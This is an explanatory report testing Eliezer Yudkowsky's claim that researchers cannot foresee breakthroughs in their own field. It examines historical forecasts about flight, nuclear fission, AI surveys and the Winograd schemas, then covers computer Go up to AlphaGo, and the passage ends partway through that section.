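# Why researchers at the frontier may not foresee breakthroughs in their own field

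## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments, companies and the public usually ask the scientists working on a new technology when it will arrive. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this is a poor way to find out. In his view, scientists judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels with their current tools. The work feels about as hard two years before a breakthrough as it does thirty years before, so they keep saying it is decades away until just before it happens. He thought that even the few people doing the decisive work often fail to see the breakthrough coming five years ahead.

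Yudkowsky's concern was artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do more or less any intellectual task that a person can. Some people had proposed leaving safety research until such a machine was clearly near. If Yudkowsky is right, this will never be clear, or will become clear too late to be useful, so a plan to wait for experts to announce a breakthrough will probably fail. He granted that people who say a breakthrough is fifty years away are sometimes correct, but argued that they would say so even if it were close.

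The word "expert" is too loose for testing this claim, because people differ greatly in how close they are to the work. In this report, an insider is anyone doing research in the field that a forecast concerns. Some insiders are problem experts, who know the task a machine is to perform, such as a professional player of the board game Go or a mathematician. Others are method experts, such as machine-learning researchers, who build the kind of system that might perform the task. A project member belongs to the team that makes the breakthrough and sees its results before publication. A superforecaster is someone well outside the field who has a measured record of accurate predictions on many subjects and usually no special knowledge of the one at hand.

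Most of the AI breakthroughs that matter for testing the claim come from neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined in layers, and the strengths of the connections between them determine what it does. A computer sets these strengths through training. The network attempts an example, a formula measures the error, and the computer adjusts each connection slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network can often handle examples that were not used in training. Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that developers can use for this process. It has grown quickly as chips improved and budgets rose, so a method that fails this year may work in a few years without any new idea.

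### Wright and Rutherford

Yudkowsky supported his claim with historical examples from aviation and nuclear physics. The earliest is Wilbur Wright, who with his brother Orville made the first powered flight on 17 December 1903. In a November 1908 speech to the Aéro Club de France, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wright admitted telling Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years".

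The circumstances fit the claim well. The brothers' 1901 glider did not produce enough lift, and they suspected an error in the formula they used to compute it. But they had broken the distance record for gliding, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who was present, assured them that nobody had ever done better. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another of Wilbur's accounts, in which he considered the time and money they had spent and the progress still needed, counted the experiments a failure, and predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He based this forecast on his own discouragement, even though his project had the best results in the world. That same autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested wing shapes. According to *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, a Library of Congress timeline, they made between 700 and 1,000 glides in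 the autumn of 1902 and increased their best distance to 622½ feet, from 389 the year before.

However, all of this comes from memory. Wilbur told the fifty-year version seven years after the event, as a joke at his own expense when he accepted a medal. Orville later remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years", and Time has printed that version as fact.

The case of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, is less clear. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped for power from atoms were talking "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as referring to anyone who thought it possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers left out this qualifier. The London Times applied the word to anyone who looked for a source of power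 in the transformation of atoms, according to its report in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. Two days after the speech, New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

Rutherford's statement was correct with its qualifier included. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but by Rutherford's figure only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the lower of his two example energies, accelerating the protons would have taken more than a hundred thousand times the energy released.

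Historians also disagree about what Rutherford privately expected. Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to irritation with wild speculation, but add that around 1930 he sought out the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence to say that nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence. In a January 1936 lecture, he said slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" if they could be produced cheaply in quantity. John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately talked down the prospect to postpone it. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast. Whether or not he is, a scientist's public statement about timing may serve some purpose other than reporting what the scientist believes.

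The Danish physicist Niels Bohr is a better example for Yudkowsky's side. In a January 1936 address that Badash and colleagues quote, he said that practical nuclear energy looked "remoter" the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The discovery that made it practical came less than three years later.

### Fermi and Szilard

That discovery was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for it in Berlin in December 1938. Although Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had begun bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, Pearson (2015) writes in *On the belated discovery of fission* that the result was "totally unexpected". It raised the obvious question of whether each splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons to split others. If so, the process would sustain itself as a chain reaction and might drive a power station or a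 bomb.

By January 1939 Fermi was at Columbia University in New York, where the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard came to urge secrecy on him. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Fermi had quickly grasped the possibility, and by one account worked out how large a hole a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. He then decided that a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons. His answer to Szilard was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote when the stakes were so high. The exchange comes from Szilard's recollections. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells it on If Anyone Builds It, a website warning of the dangers of AI. Byers (2002) recounts in *Fermi and Szilard* that the project team in Chicago achieved the first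 self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

Yudkowsky presents this as Fermi being 90 per cent sure of an impossibility three years before achieving it himself. The arithmetic is fair, but the story is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fermi was judging whether a chain reaction was possible, while Yudkowsky's claim is about predicting when a breakthrough will come. Nor does Fermi's estimate have to be a mistake, because events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so nobody can measure it from a single case. Fermi also changed his mind quickly. By late February a science news service was quoting him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible, and by mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated about two neutrons per fission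 from their own experiments.

The physicists' doubts about a bomb lasted longer. By Byers's account, it took Fermi two more years to believe that anyone could build one. Bohr doubted it too, and the leading French team thought a bomb was many years off, if it came at all. Weart points out that they were entirely correct about the bomb as they then pictured it, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. The materials that eventually worked were the rare isotope uranium-235 and plutonium, but nobody had seriously considered separating out a large amount of the first or had yet discovered the second. The physicists had estimated the difficulty of the goal from the only route they knew, which is the habit Yudkowsky describes. Badash and colleagues sum up the mood of 1939 as a belief that the next generation would make the weapon, if there was to be one, but it took six years.

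Szilard had much the same evidence as Fermi in January 1939 but reached a different conclusion. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, when Rutherford's remark annoyed him into looking for a way to prove it wrong. He realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two would sustain a chain reaction. He filed patents from the spring of 1934 and assigned the key idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. British physicists correctly judged that the mechanisms he proposed were unworkable. He had hoped to use beryllium and then indium, but neither could sustain a chain reaction.

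Retellings tend to leave out the end of that search. In the last days of 1938, as the Berlin chemists were arriving at their result, Szilard wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He cabled a month later to cancel the request. So the one physicist who had spent five years expecting a chain reaction gave up on it almost exactly when it became possible. This supports Yudkowsky more than anything Fermi said does, since it suggests that even a believer could not tell that the breakthrough was getting closer.

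It is hard to say how far the two men's expectations differed. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the thing would happen and taking precautions. They could have agreed that the chance was ten per cent and still disagreed about how to respond to it. Szilard was also wrong about some things. In January 1939 he expected bombs but doubted that nuclear power would ever be profitable. Because the two were soon working on the same experiments, their disagreement cannot show whether distance from the work helps or hurts a forecaster.

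### Why such stories prove little

People retell these episodes because the forecasts were far off, and nobody collects stories about scientists who said "fifty years" and then waited fifty years. "Fifty years" is most naturally a median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. Suppose experts say it of a hundred unrelated inventions, that they are perfectly calibrated, and that each invention has the same chance of arriving in any given year. That chance is about 1.4 per cent, so nearly three of the hundred will arrive within two years. A writer who collects those three will have stories just like Wilbur Wright's, even though no expert made a mistake.

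Badash and colleagues followed the wider discussion of atomic energy over four decades and found eminent scientists on every side, which the anecdotes leave out. Some insiders expected too much. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles, and in 1933 the Berlin physicist Arno Brasch put his hopes in lightning, which he and a colleague had tapped on a Swiss mountain to accelerate particles. When a news agency gathered reactions to Rutherford's speech, Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau identified exactly what was missing, a reaction that neutrons start and that releases further neutrons. At the 1935 Nobel ceremony, Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted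 explosive chain reactions. Working outside the field did not guarantee foresight either. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane guessed in 1924 that atomic energy would come after travel to the Moon.

*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter dated 1 January 1908, records one of aviation's forgotten failed forecasts. Wright reminded his friend that two years earlier three leading figures of French aviation had promised to surpass the Wrights' feats within three months, and had not done so. He also repeated his own prediction that anyone else would need at least five years for "an independent solution of the flying problem". That prediction is hard to judge right or wrong because he did not say what would count as a solution.

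A fair test therefore needs forecasts that people wrote down and dated beforehand, about events definite enough for a stranger to score. AI research has unusually many such events because so much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A forecast that some system will reach 90 per cent on a named benchmark by a named date can be scored with little dispute. The test must also include both the forecasts that came true and those whose deadline passed without the predicted event. The latter are easy to miss, because anyone who starts from a list of breakthroughs and looks back at what experts had said will find many who expected them later than they came, but nobody who confidently expected a breakthrough that has still not come.

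Such a record makes it possible to check whether insiders err in one direction. If they nearly always expect breakthroughs too late, their forecasts can be corrected by moving the dates earlier. If they err in both directions, moving the dates will not help, and it is more sensible to allow for a much wider range of dates than they offer.

The other question is whether insiders do worse than people further away. Problem experts, method experts, project members and superforecasters have sometimes answered the same question before the same event, so their accuracy can be compared. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't imply that outsiders do better. A physicist who judges timing by how hard the work is with current tools may judge it poorly, but someone who has never used those tools could easily do worse.

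## The argument for the claim, step by step

Yudkowsky made his case in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where groups of three students sat filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student sitting alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish, so each of them checks the others' faces and sees only calm. A fire alarm solves the problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He argued that artificial general intelligence will have no such alarm, and most of his reasons concern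 the researchers the public would expect to sound it.

### Not seeing how to do it

Yudkowsky observed that when heads of AI laboratories write for the public, they usually give three reasons for thinking that general intelligence is far off. They don't know how to build it, they find it very hard to get even today's results, and they see every day how stupid their systems are. On the first, he argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. To know that a goal is decades away, a scientist would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find, and people rarely know that until they have almost finished.

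An expert who can't see a way to make something work has also usually considered only a few ways. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, attributes pessimistic forecasts to fixing on one scenario, when a technology needs only one path to succeed. The physicists who pictured a uranium bomb weighing tons made this kind of mistake. Suppose an invention has ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. An expert who studies only the most familiar route will correctly conclude that it will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is 65 per cent. Real routes often share obstacles, which lowers that figure.

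Yudkowsky next argues that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in the world are able to make it, and that most scientists in the field know less than those people do. He thinks these scientists use their own knowledge to estimate how far off the breakthrough is, without correcting for the difference. By the autumn of 1942, Fermi could see that the Chicago reactor would work because he was running the project, while a physicist elsewhere could reasonably have thought it was fifty years off. Yudkowsky doubted that even someone who sees the leading project's reports could confidently forecast timing more than a year or two ahead.

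Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of machine learning and expected general intelligence later than Yudkowsky did, answered him in the comments. She agreed that a laboratory might be hiding something far ahead of the published work, but said that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. As a rough test, she considered her reactions to new papers from the top conferences. About half the time she was surprised by what machines could now do, and about half the time she was surprised that they couldn't do it already. If hidden research were far ahead of published work, she would expect more surprises of the first kind.

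A lack of visible signs is weaker evidence against a coming breakthrough when a field keeps its results secret. Suppose someone thinks a breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of coming within two years, and that half of all such breakthroughs give visible signs beforehand. Seeing no signs should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent. If only one in ten gives signs, the estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent. Wartime physics was close to the second case. AI in 2017 was probably closer to the first, because the leading laboratories published much of their work, so Constantin's point had some force then, but it has less wherever laboratories hold results back.

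### What better tools do to a forecast

The laboratory heads' second reason is that today's results take so much work. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how far back they would have to go to find a time when the whole research community could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers had gained faster chips, ready-made software and more reliable training methods. He suspected that scientists who say "decades" don't account for such gains.

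An example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose a team has a task that would take 32 years at today's pace, but its productivity doubles every year. After t years, the team works 2^t times as fast as it does now. By year T, it has done the equivalent of (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years of work at today's pace, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. This total reaches 32 when 2^T is about 23.2, so the team finishes in roughly 4.5 years. If productivity doubles only every two years, the task takes about 7 years, and if it doubles every five years, about 12. With yearly doubling, even a task ten times as large would take less than 8 years.

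Suppose that each year the team in the same example estimates the time left by working out exactly how much remains and dividing by its current speed, without allowing for further improvement.

| Years from now | Their estimate of the years left | Actual years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Every estimate is too long, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the estimates also fall quickly, and two and a half years before the end the team's estimate is seven years. So improving tools can explain forecasts that are too late, but they can't by themselves explain a scientist who says "fifty years" right up to the end. That scientist must also have little idea how much work remains. A team that knew this could notice that its estimate had halved in a year and correct for it.

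The calculation also assumes that better tools speed up all of the work. If a quarter of it, or eight years' worth, can't go any faster, the project will take at least eight years however good the tools become. Constantin had similar doubts. She thought most of the gains on benchmarks came from more computing power, and that general intelligence would also need new theoretical ideas. She didn't claim to know how long those would take.

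Yudkowsky argued that researchers don't notice their tools improving because they move on to harder tasks as soon as the old ones become easy. Nobody pays a high salary for something a student can do in a week. Their work therefore always feels difficult, however near a breakthrough is. He thought Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" expressed the weariness this causes.

This is a good reason to ignore the feeling, but researchers have other evidence. They can remember which problems were hard five years ago and count how many are now routine. They can also extrapolate trends, which means extending a measured curve without asking how the next step will be achieved. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, argue that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy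 has been remarkably regular, and that AI scores in game playing and computer vision show similar regularity. An insider who uses those curves has evidence that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address.

### The twenty-sided die

The most serious objection came from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, in a comment on the essay. He gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one, which takes 20 rolls on average. Just before the roll that produces the one, you will still expect to need 20 more. You know in advance that your last forecast will be badly wrong, but you have no way to make a better one.

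The die has a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a breakthrough has a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the average remaining wait is 20 years, however long people have already waited. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore say "20 years" every year until the breakthrough comes. About 14 per cent of such breakthroughs will come within three years of any forecast, since 1 − 0.95³ is about 0.14.

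Garrabrant's objection doesn't affect the essay's practical conclusion, because someone who is right to say "20 years" every year gives no more warning than someone who says it out of habit. Yudkowsky guessed that the best forecasters of the past had probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both a day before the event and decades before it. But the objection does undermine his diagnosis. If good forecasters are surprised too, a scientist's surprise doesn't prove that scientists confuse difficulty with distance. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, made the related complaint that the historical cases are a biased sample.

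Another commenter replied that a forecasting method ought to do better than chance. The disagreement is mainly about this point. Earlier rolls of a die don't help predict the next one, but a research field produces papers, test scores and budgets that anyone can follow. A forecaster who keeps saying "20 years" is making a mistake if those show the hazard rate rising, but is correct if they don't.

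In a fair set of forecasts, bias would show up as too many early arrivals. With a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, half of the breakthroughs should arrive between about 6 and 27 years after the forecast, and 13 per cent should take more than 40 years, nearly as many as arrive within three. Waiting 40 years to score a forecast about AI is impractical, so short-range probabilities are more useful. Suppose experts give ten unrelated breakthroughs a 14 per cent chance each of arriving within three years. One or two should arrive, and if four or more do, the experts were probably too cautious, because that would happen by luck only about 4 per cent of the time.

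The probability that an expert gave to an early arrival also matters. An estimate of "20 years" in the sense of the die allows a 14 per cent chance of arrival within three years. An expert who gives the same average but calls arrival within three years practically impossible is making a much stronger claim, and a single early breakthrough is strong evidence against it. If other people with the same information repeatedly gave earlier dates and were right, that would also be evidence of bias.

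### The least impressive thing AI could not do

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that most long forecasts rest on no model of progress. His main evidence is a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers on stage agreed that general intelligence was very far off. During questions, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident could not be done in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more hesitantly than they had spoken before. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was confident that AI would not score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding.

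Yudkowsky didn't name the conference, but it was probably the one that *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) documents. He appears in the group photograph. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, whom Yudkowsky remembered as present, was one of eight researchers on a panel about human-level AI there on 7 January 2017.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no predictions ready, but other explanations are possible. He had asked for the easiest impossible thing, which is much harder to name than something impossible. A doctor can be sure that a patient won't run a marathon next month without knowing the shortest distance the patient can't run. The panellists also risked embarrassment in front of their colleagues, and Yudkowsky joked that if they named anything too feasible, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. Still, people who were sure about the next several decades should have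 been able to name something quickly, even if it was much harder than the easiest impossible thing, so the silence is some evidence for Yudkowsky's interpretation.

The outcomes of the two predictions are more informative. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. People rarely notice any ambiguity, and in most studies they answer more than 90 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas as a test in 2010 because he thought a machine would need common sense to pass.

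*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test. At the only competition, in 2016, the best program scored 58 per cent on a related set of pronoun problems. A few months after the panel, Yudkowsky reported a big breakthrough and linked to a paper reporting scores of up to 70 per cent. This is probably a 2017 result that Kocijan and colleagues mark as coming from a modified version of the test, usually a hand-picked subset. Another 2017 program scored only 52.8 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. In June 2018, *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) reported a score of 63.7 per cent, using neural networks, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, to judge which reading was more likely.

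If the panel was the one in January 2017, that was the best published score on the standard set when the two years ended, and the prediction was narrowly correct. By June 2019 a program had scored 89 per cent on another collection of schemas, and in November one scored 90.1 per cent on the standard set. Researchers had also built a much larger collection, filtered to remove easy examples, and by 2021 a program had scored 91 per cent on it.

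The people who designed the test were more surprised than the panellist should have been. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop it and co-wrote its history, had assumed that a machine would have to solve the problems as people do, by using common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to warn Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for solving the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. That April the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably work it out. In 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built one of the first programs to do much better than chance. All of these people were insiders, but those who judged the difficulty by how humans solve the problems overestimated it.

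The dishwasher took far longer. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, by the robot maker Figure, explains why handling dishes is hard. A robot has to separate them from cluttered stacks, turn them around, grip slippery or fragile items precisely and place them in racks that allow about a centimetre of error. On 27 January 2026 Figure released a demonstration in which a humanoid robot walked around a full-sized kitchen, emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets, refilled the machine and started it (Ngo 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). This took 61 separate actions over four minutes, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* states that no human intervened.

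That was nine years after the panel, and it may not quite fulfill the prediction. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic, so the robot was unlikely to break them. Figure didn't publish an error rate or the number of attempts. By August 2026, Tau Robotics was offering San Francisco households a cleaning robot for $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, but experts expected wider adoption to take years.

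So both panellists were right, which weakens the anecdote as evidence that experts can't forecast. But they had classed both feats as just out of reach, and the schemas took less than three years while the dishwasher took about nine. Someone who moved both dates earlier to correct for pessimism would have done better on the schemas and worse on the dishwasher. A wide range of dates would have covered both.

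### A 77-year difference in wording

Yudkowsky's other evidence that forecasters have no model was a survey by Grace and colleagues. In May and June 2016, they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked most of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, there was a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years. They asked the rest when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation, and the corresponding figure was 122 years. Yudkowsky gave the figures as 44 and 121, apparently because he was counting from 2017.

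An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The estimated date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, yet it was 77 years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people produce numbers like these when someone asks them for an estimate they can't make and they have a sense of which answer is socially acceptable.

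One commenter suggested a simpler cause. The researchers who got the question about all occupations had first answered questions about single jobs, and after giving a late date for a difficult job, they would want to give an even later one for all jobs together. Another commenter confirmed that respondents answered questions about four occupations, then named one they expected machines to take over especially late, and only then answered the question about all occupations. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey with academic partners, also says this question came at the end of such a sequence.

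The numbers for single occupations support this explanation. Researchers expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, depending on where the researchers had studied. They expected it to take 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, one of the four occupations. People who had just given an answer like that could hardly say that machines would be able to do every job in 45 years.

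But this explanation only moves the contradiction to an earlier question. AI research is itself a task, so if machines can do every task within 45 years, they can't need 80 years or more to master AI research. The order of the questions may explain why the gap became so wide, but the respondents still hadn't compared their answers with any consistent picture of how progress would go. Even the commenter who proposed the explanation thought the result was strong evidence that they hadn't spent five minutes thinking beforehand. The gap persisted in the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports dates of 2047 and 2116.

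Other results from 2016 suggest the same lack of a shared method. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's answer. Constantin admitted that when people pressed her for dates, her numbers were inconsistent with each other.

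All this is good evidence that the dates were unreliable, but not that they were too late. People with no model can err in either direction, and the same survey produced two answers 77 years apart.

### Two findings from psychology

The planning fallacy, one of the best-known findings about how people forecast their own work, conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term in 1979 for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had named. When making predictions, people thought mainly about their plan for the task and little about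 how earlier plans had turned out.

If scientists behave like those students, project members should expect their breakthroughs too early. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because he was describing people who can't see how to reach the goal, whereas the students knew exactly what they had to do. A scientist with no route may give a date that is much too late, then find a route and give one that is too early because the plan leaves out what will go wrong. Buehler and his colleagues also found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. A researcher commenting on a rival laboratory's project is an observer, so the same scientist could be too hopeful about their own project and too gloomy about a rival's.

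But a student thesis is a familiar job that takes weeks, and nobody had ever built a machine with general intelligence. The experiments are a reason to expect errors in both directions, but we can't tell from them how large the errors will be for a breakthrough that may take decades.

The other finding concerns when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions very quickly. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition deserves trust if the expert's surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, and their confidence is no guide to whether they are right.

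Machine-learning researchers meet the conditions for part of their work. They run many experiments and soon find out which ones succeeded, so a researcher's hunch that a method will fail next week may be quite reliable. A researcher who forecasts a breakthrough twenty years away gets feedback only once, after twenty years, and the next breakthrough may be nothing like that one. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job often don't recognize where that skill ends, and other people are likely to make the same mistake about them.

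Their conditions imply only that experts' instincts about distant events have had no chance to improve, not that their forecasts will be too early or too late. Forecasters can learn from predicting next year's benchmark scores because the answer arrives within months. Superforecasters get this kind of practice, but few AI researchers have ever kept a record of scored predictions, even though they know far more about the systems.

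## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo, 2006 to 2016

The board game Go makes a better test case than atomic power, because anyone can tell whether a program given no head start has beaten a professional player. People had also been publishing forecasts of that event for nearly twenty years before it happened. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player in the world.

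### Why Go was hard for machines

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. The rules are simpler than those of chess but allow far more possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts a typical game of Go at about 150 moves with 250 choices per move, compared with 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess.

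Go was hard for computers partly because of the number of possible games, and partly because nobody had a formula for scoring positions like the one used in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up the pieces and adjusting for where they stood. In Go, all stones are identical, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may not become clear until much later in the game. Strong players judge this by recognising patterns. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) described one of the best programs of the time, which relied on about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic rules, such as "attack a weak group", that its programmer had written in by hand.

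### Scoring positions with random games

In 2006 researchers found a way to judge Go positions without a formula. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays the game out from a position many times with random moves and counts the wins. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who worked on Go programs at the University of Alberta, explained it in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014). If random games end in a win 73 per cent of the time after one move and 54 per cent after another, the first move is probably better. The average result over thousands of games is informative even though each game is played terribly.

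The program repeats four steps. From the current position, it follows promising moves to the edge of the tree of positions it has explored. It then plays a random game from there to the end, adds the result to the record of every position along the path, and adds one new position to the tree. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most wins, because a record of 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is more trustworthy than one of 7 wins in 10.

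In the first step, the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The Hungarian researchers Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári compared this to a gambler choosing among slot machines, who should sometimes try one that has paid badly so far in case it hides a jackpot. Their rule gives each move the score

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 60 games out of 100, and another has won 5 out of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second move next, even though it has won less often. As that move's count rises, its bonus shrinks.

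The new programs improved quickly. In August 2009 Alberta's program Fuego won an even game against Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on the small 9-by-9 board that beginners use. On the full board, programs still needed a handicap of extra stones at the start. Crazy Stone, written by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap. Each handicap stone makes up for a difference of about one amateur rank, or dan.

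### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. One kind, the policy network, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier result. This let the search concentrate on moves that a good player might consider.

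DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the computer adjusted the connections to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move.

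The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained one on human games, but it memorised those games and did much worse on new ones, because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result. The team solved this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. The resulting network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

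At each step, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result so far and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is now the number of times the search has tried that move. The search therefore tries natural-looking moves early, but keeps returning to them only if they produce good results. AlphaGo scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

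AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, who won two of their five faster, informal games. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo*. Taylor (2016) reports in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* that tens of millions of people then watched online as AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul.

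### Forecasts that were too late

The best-known forecast is a tentative one from 1997. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told The New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go -- maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after learning the game for a few months. Hut was a Go fan but didn't play professionally or build Go programs, so he was an outsider with some knowledge of the problem.

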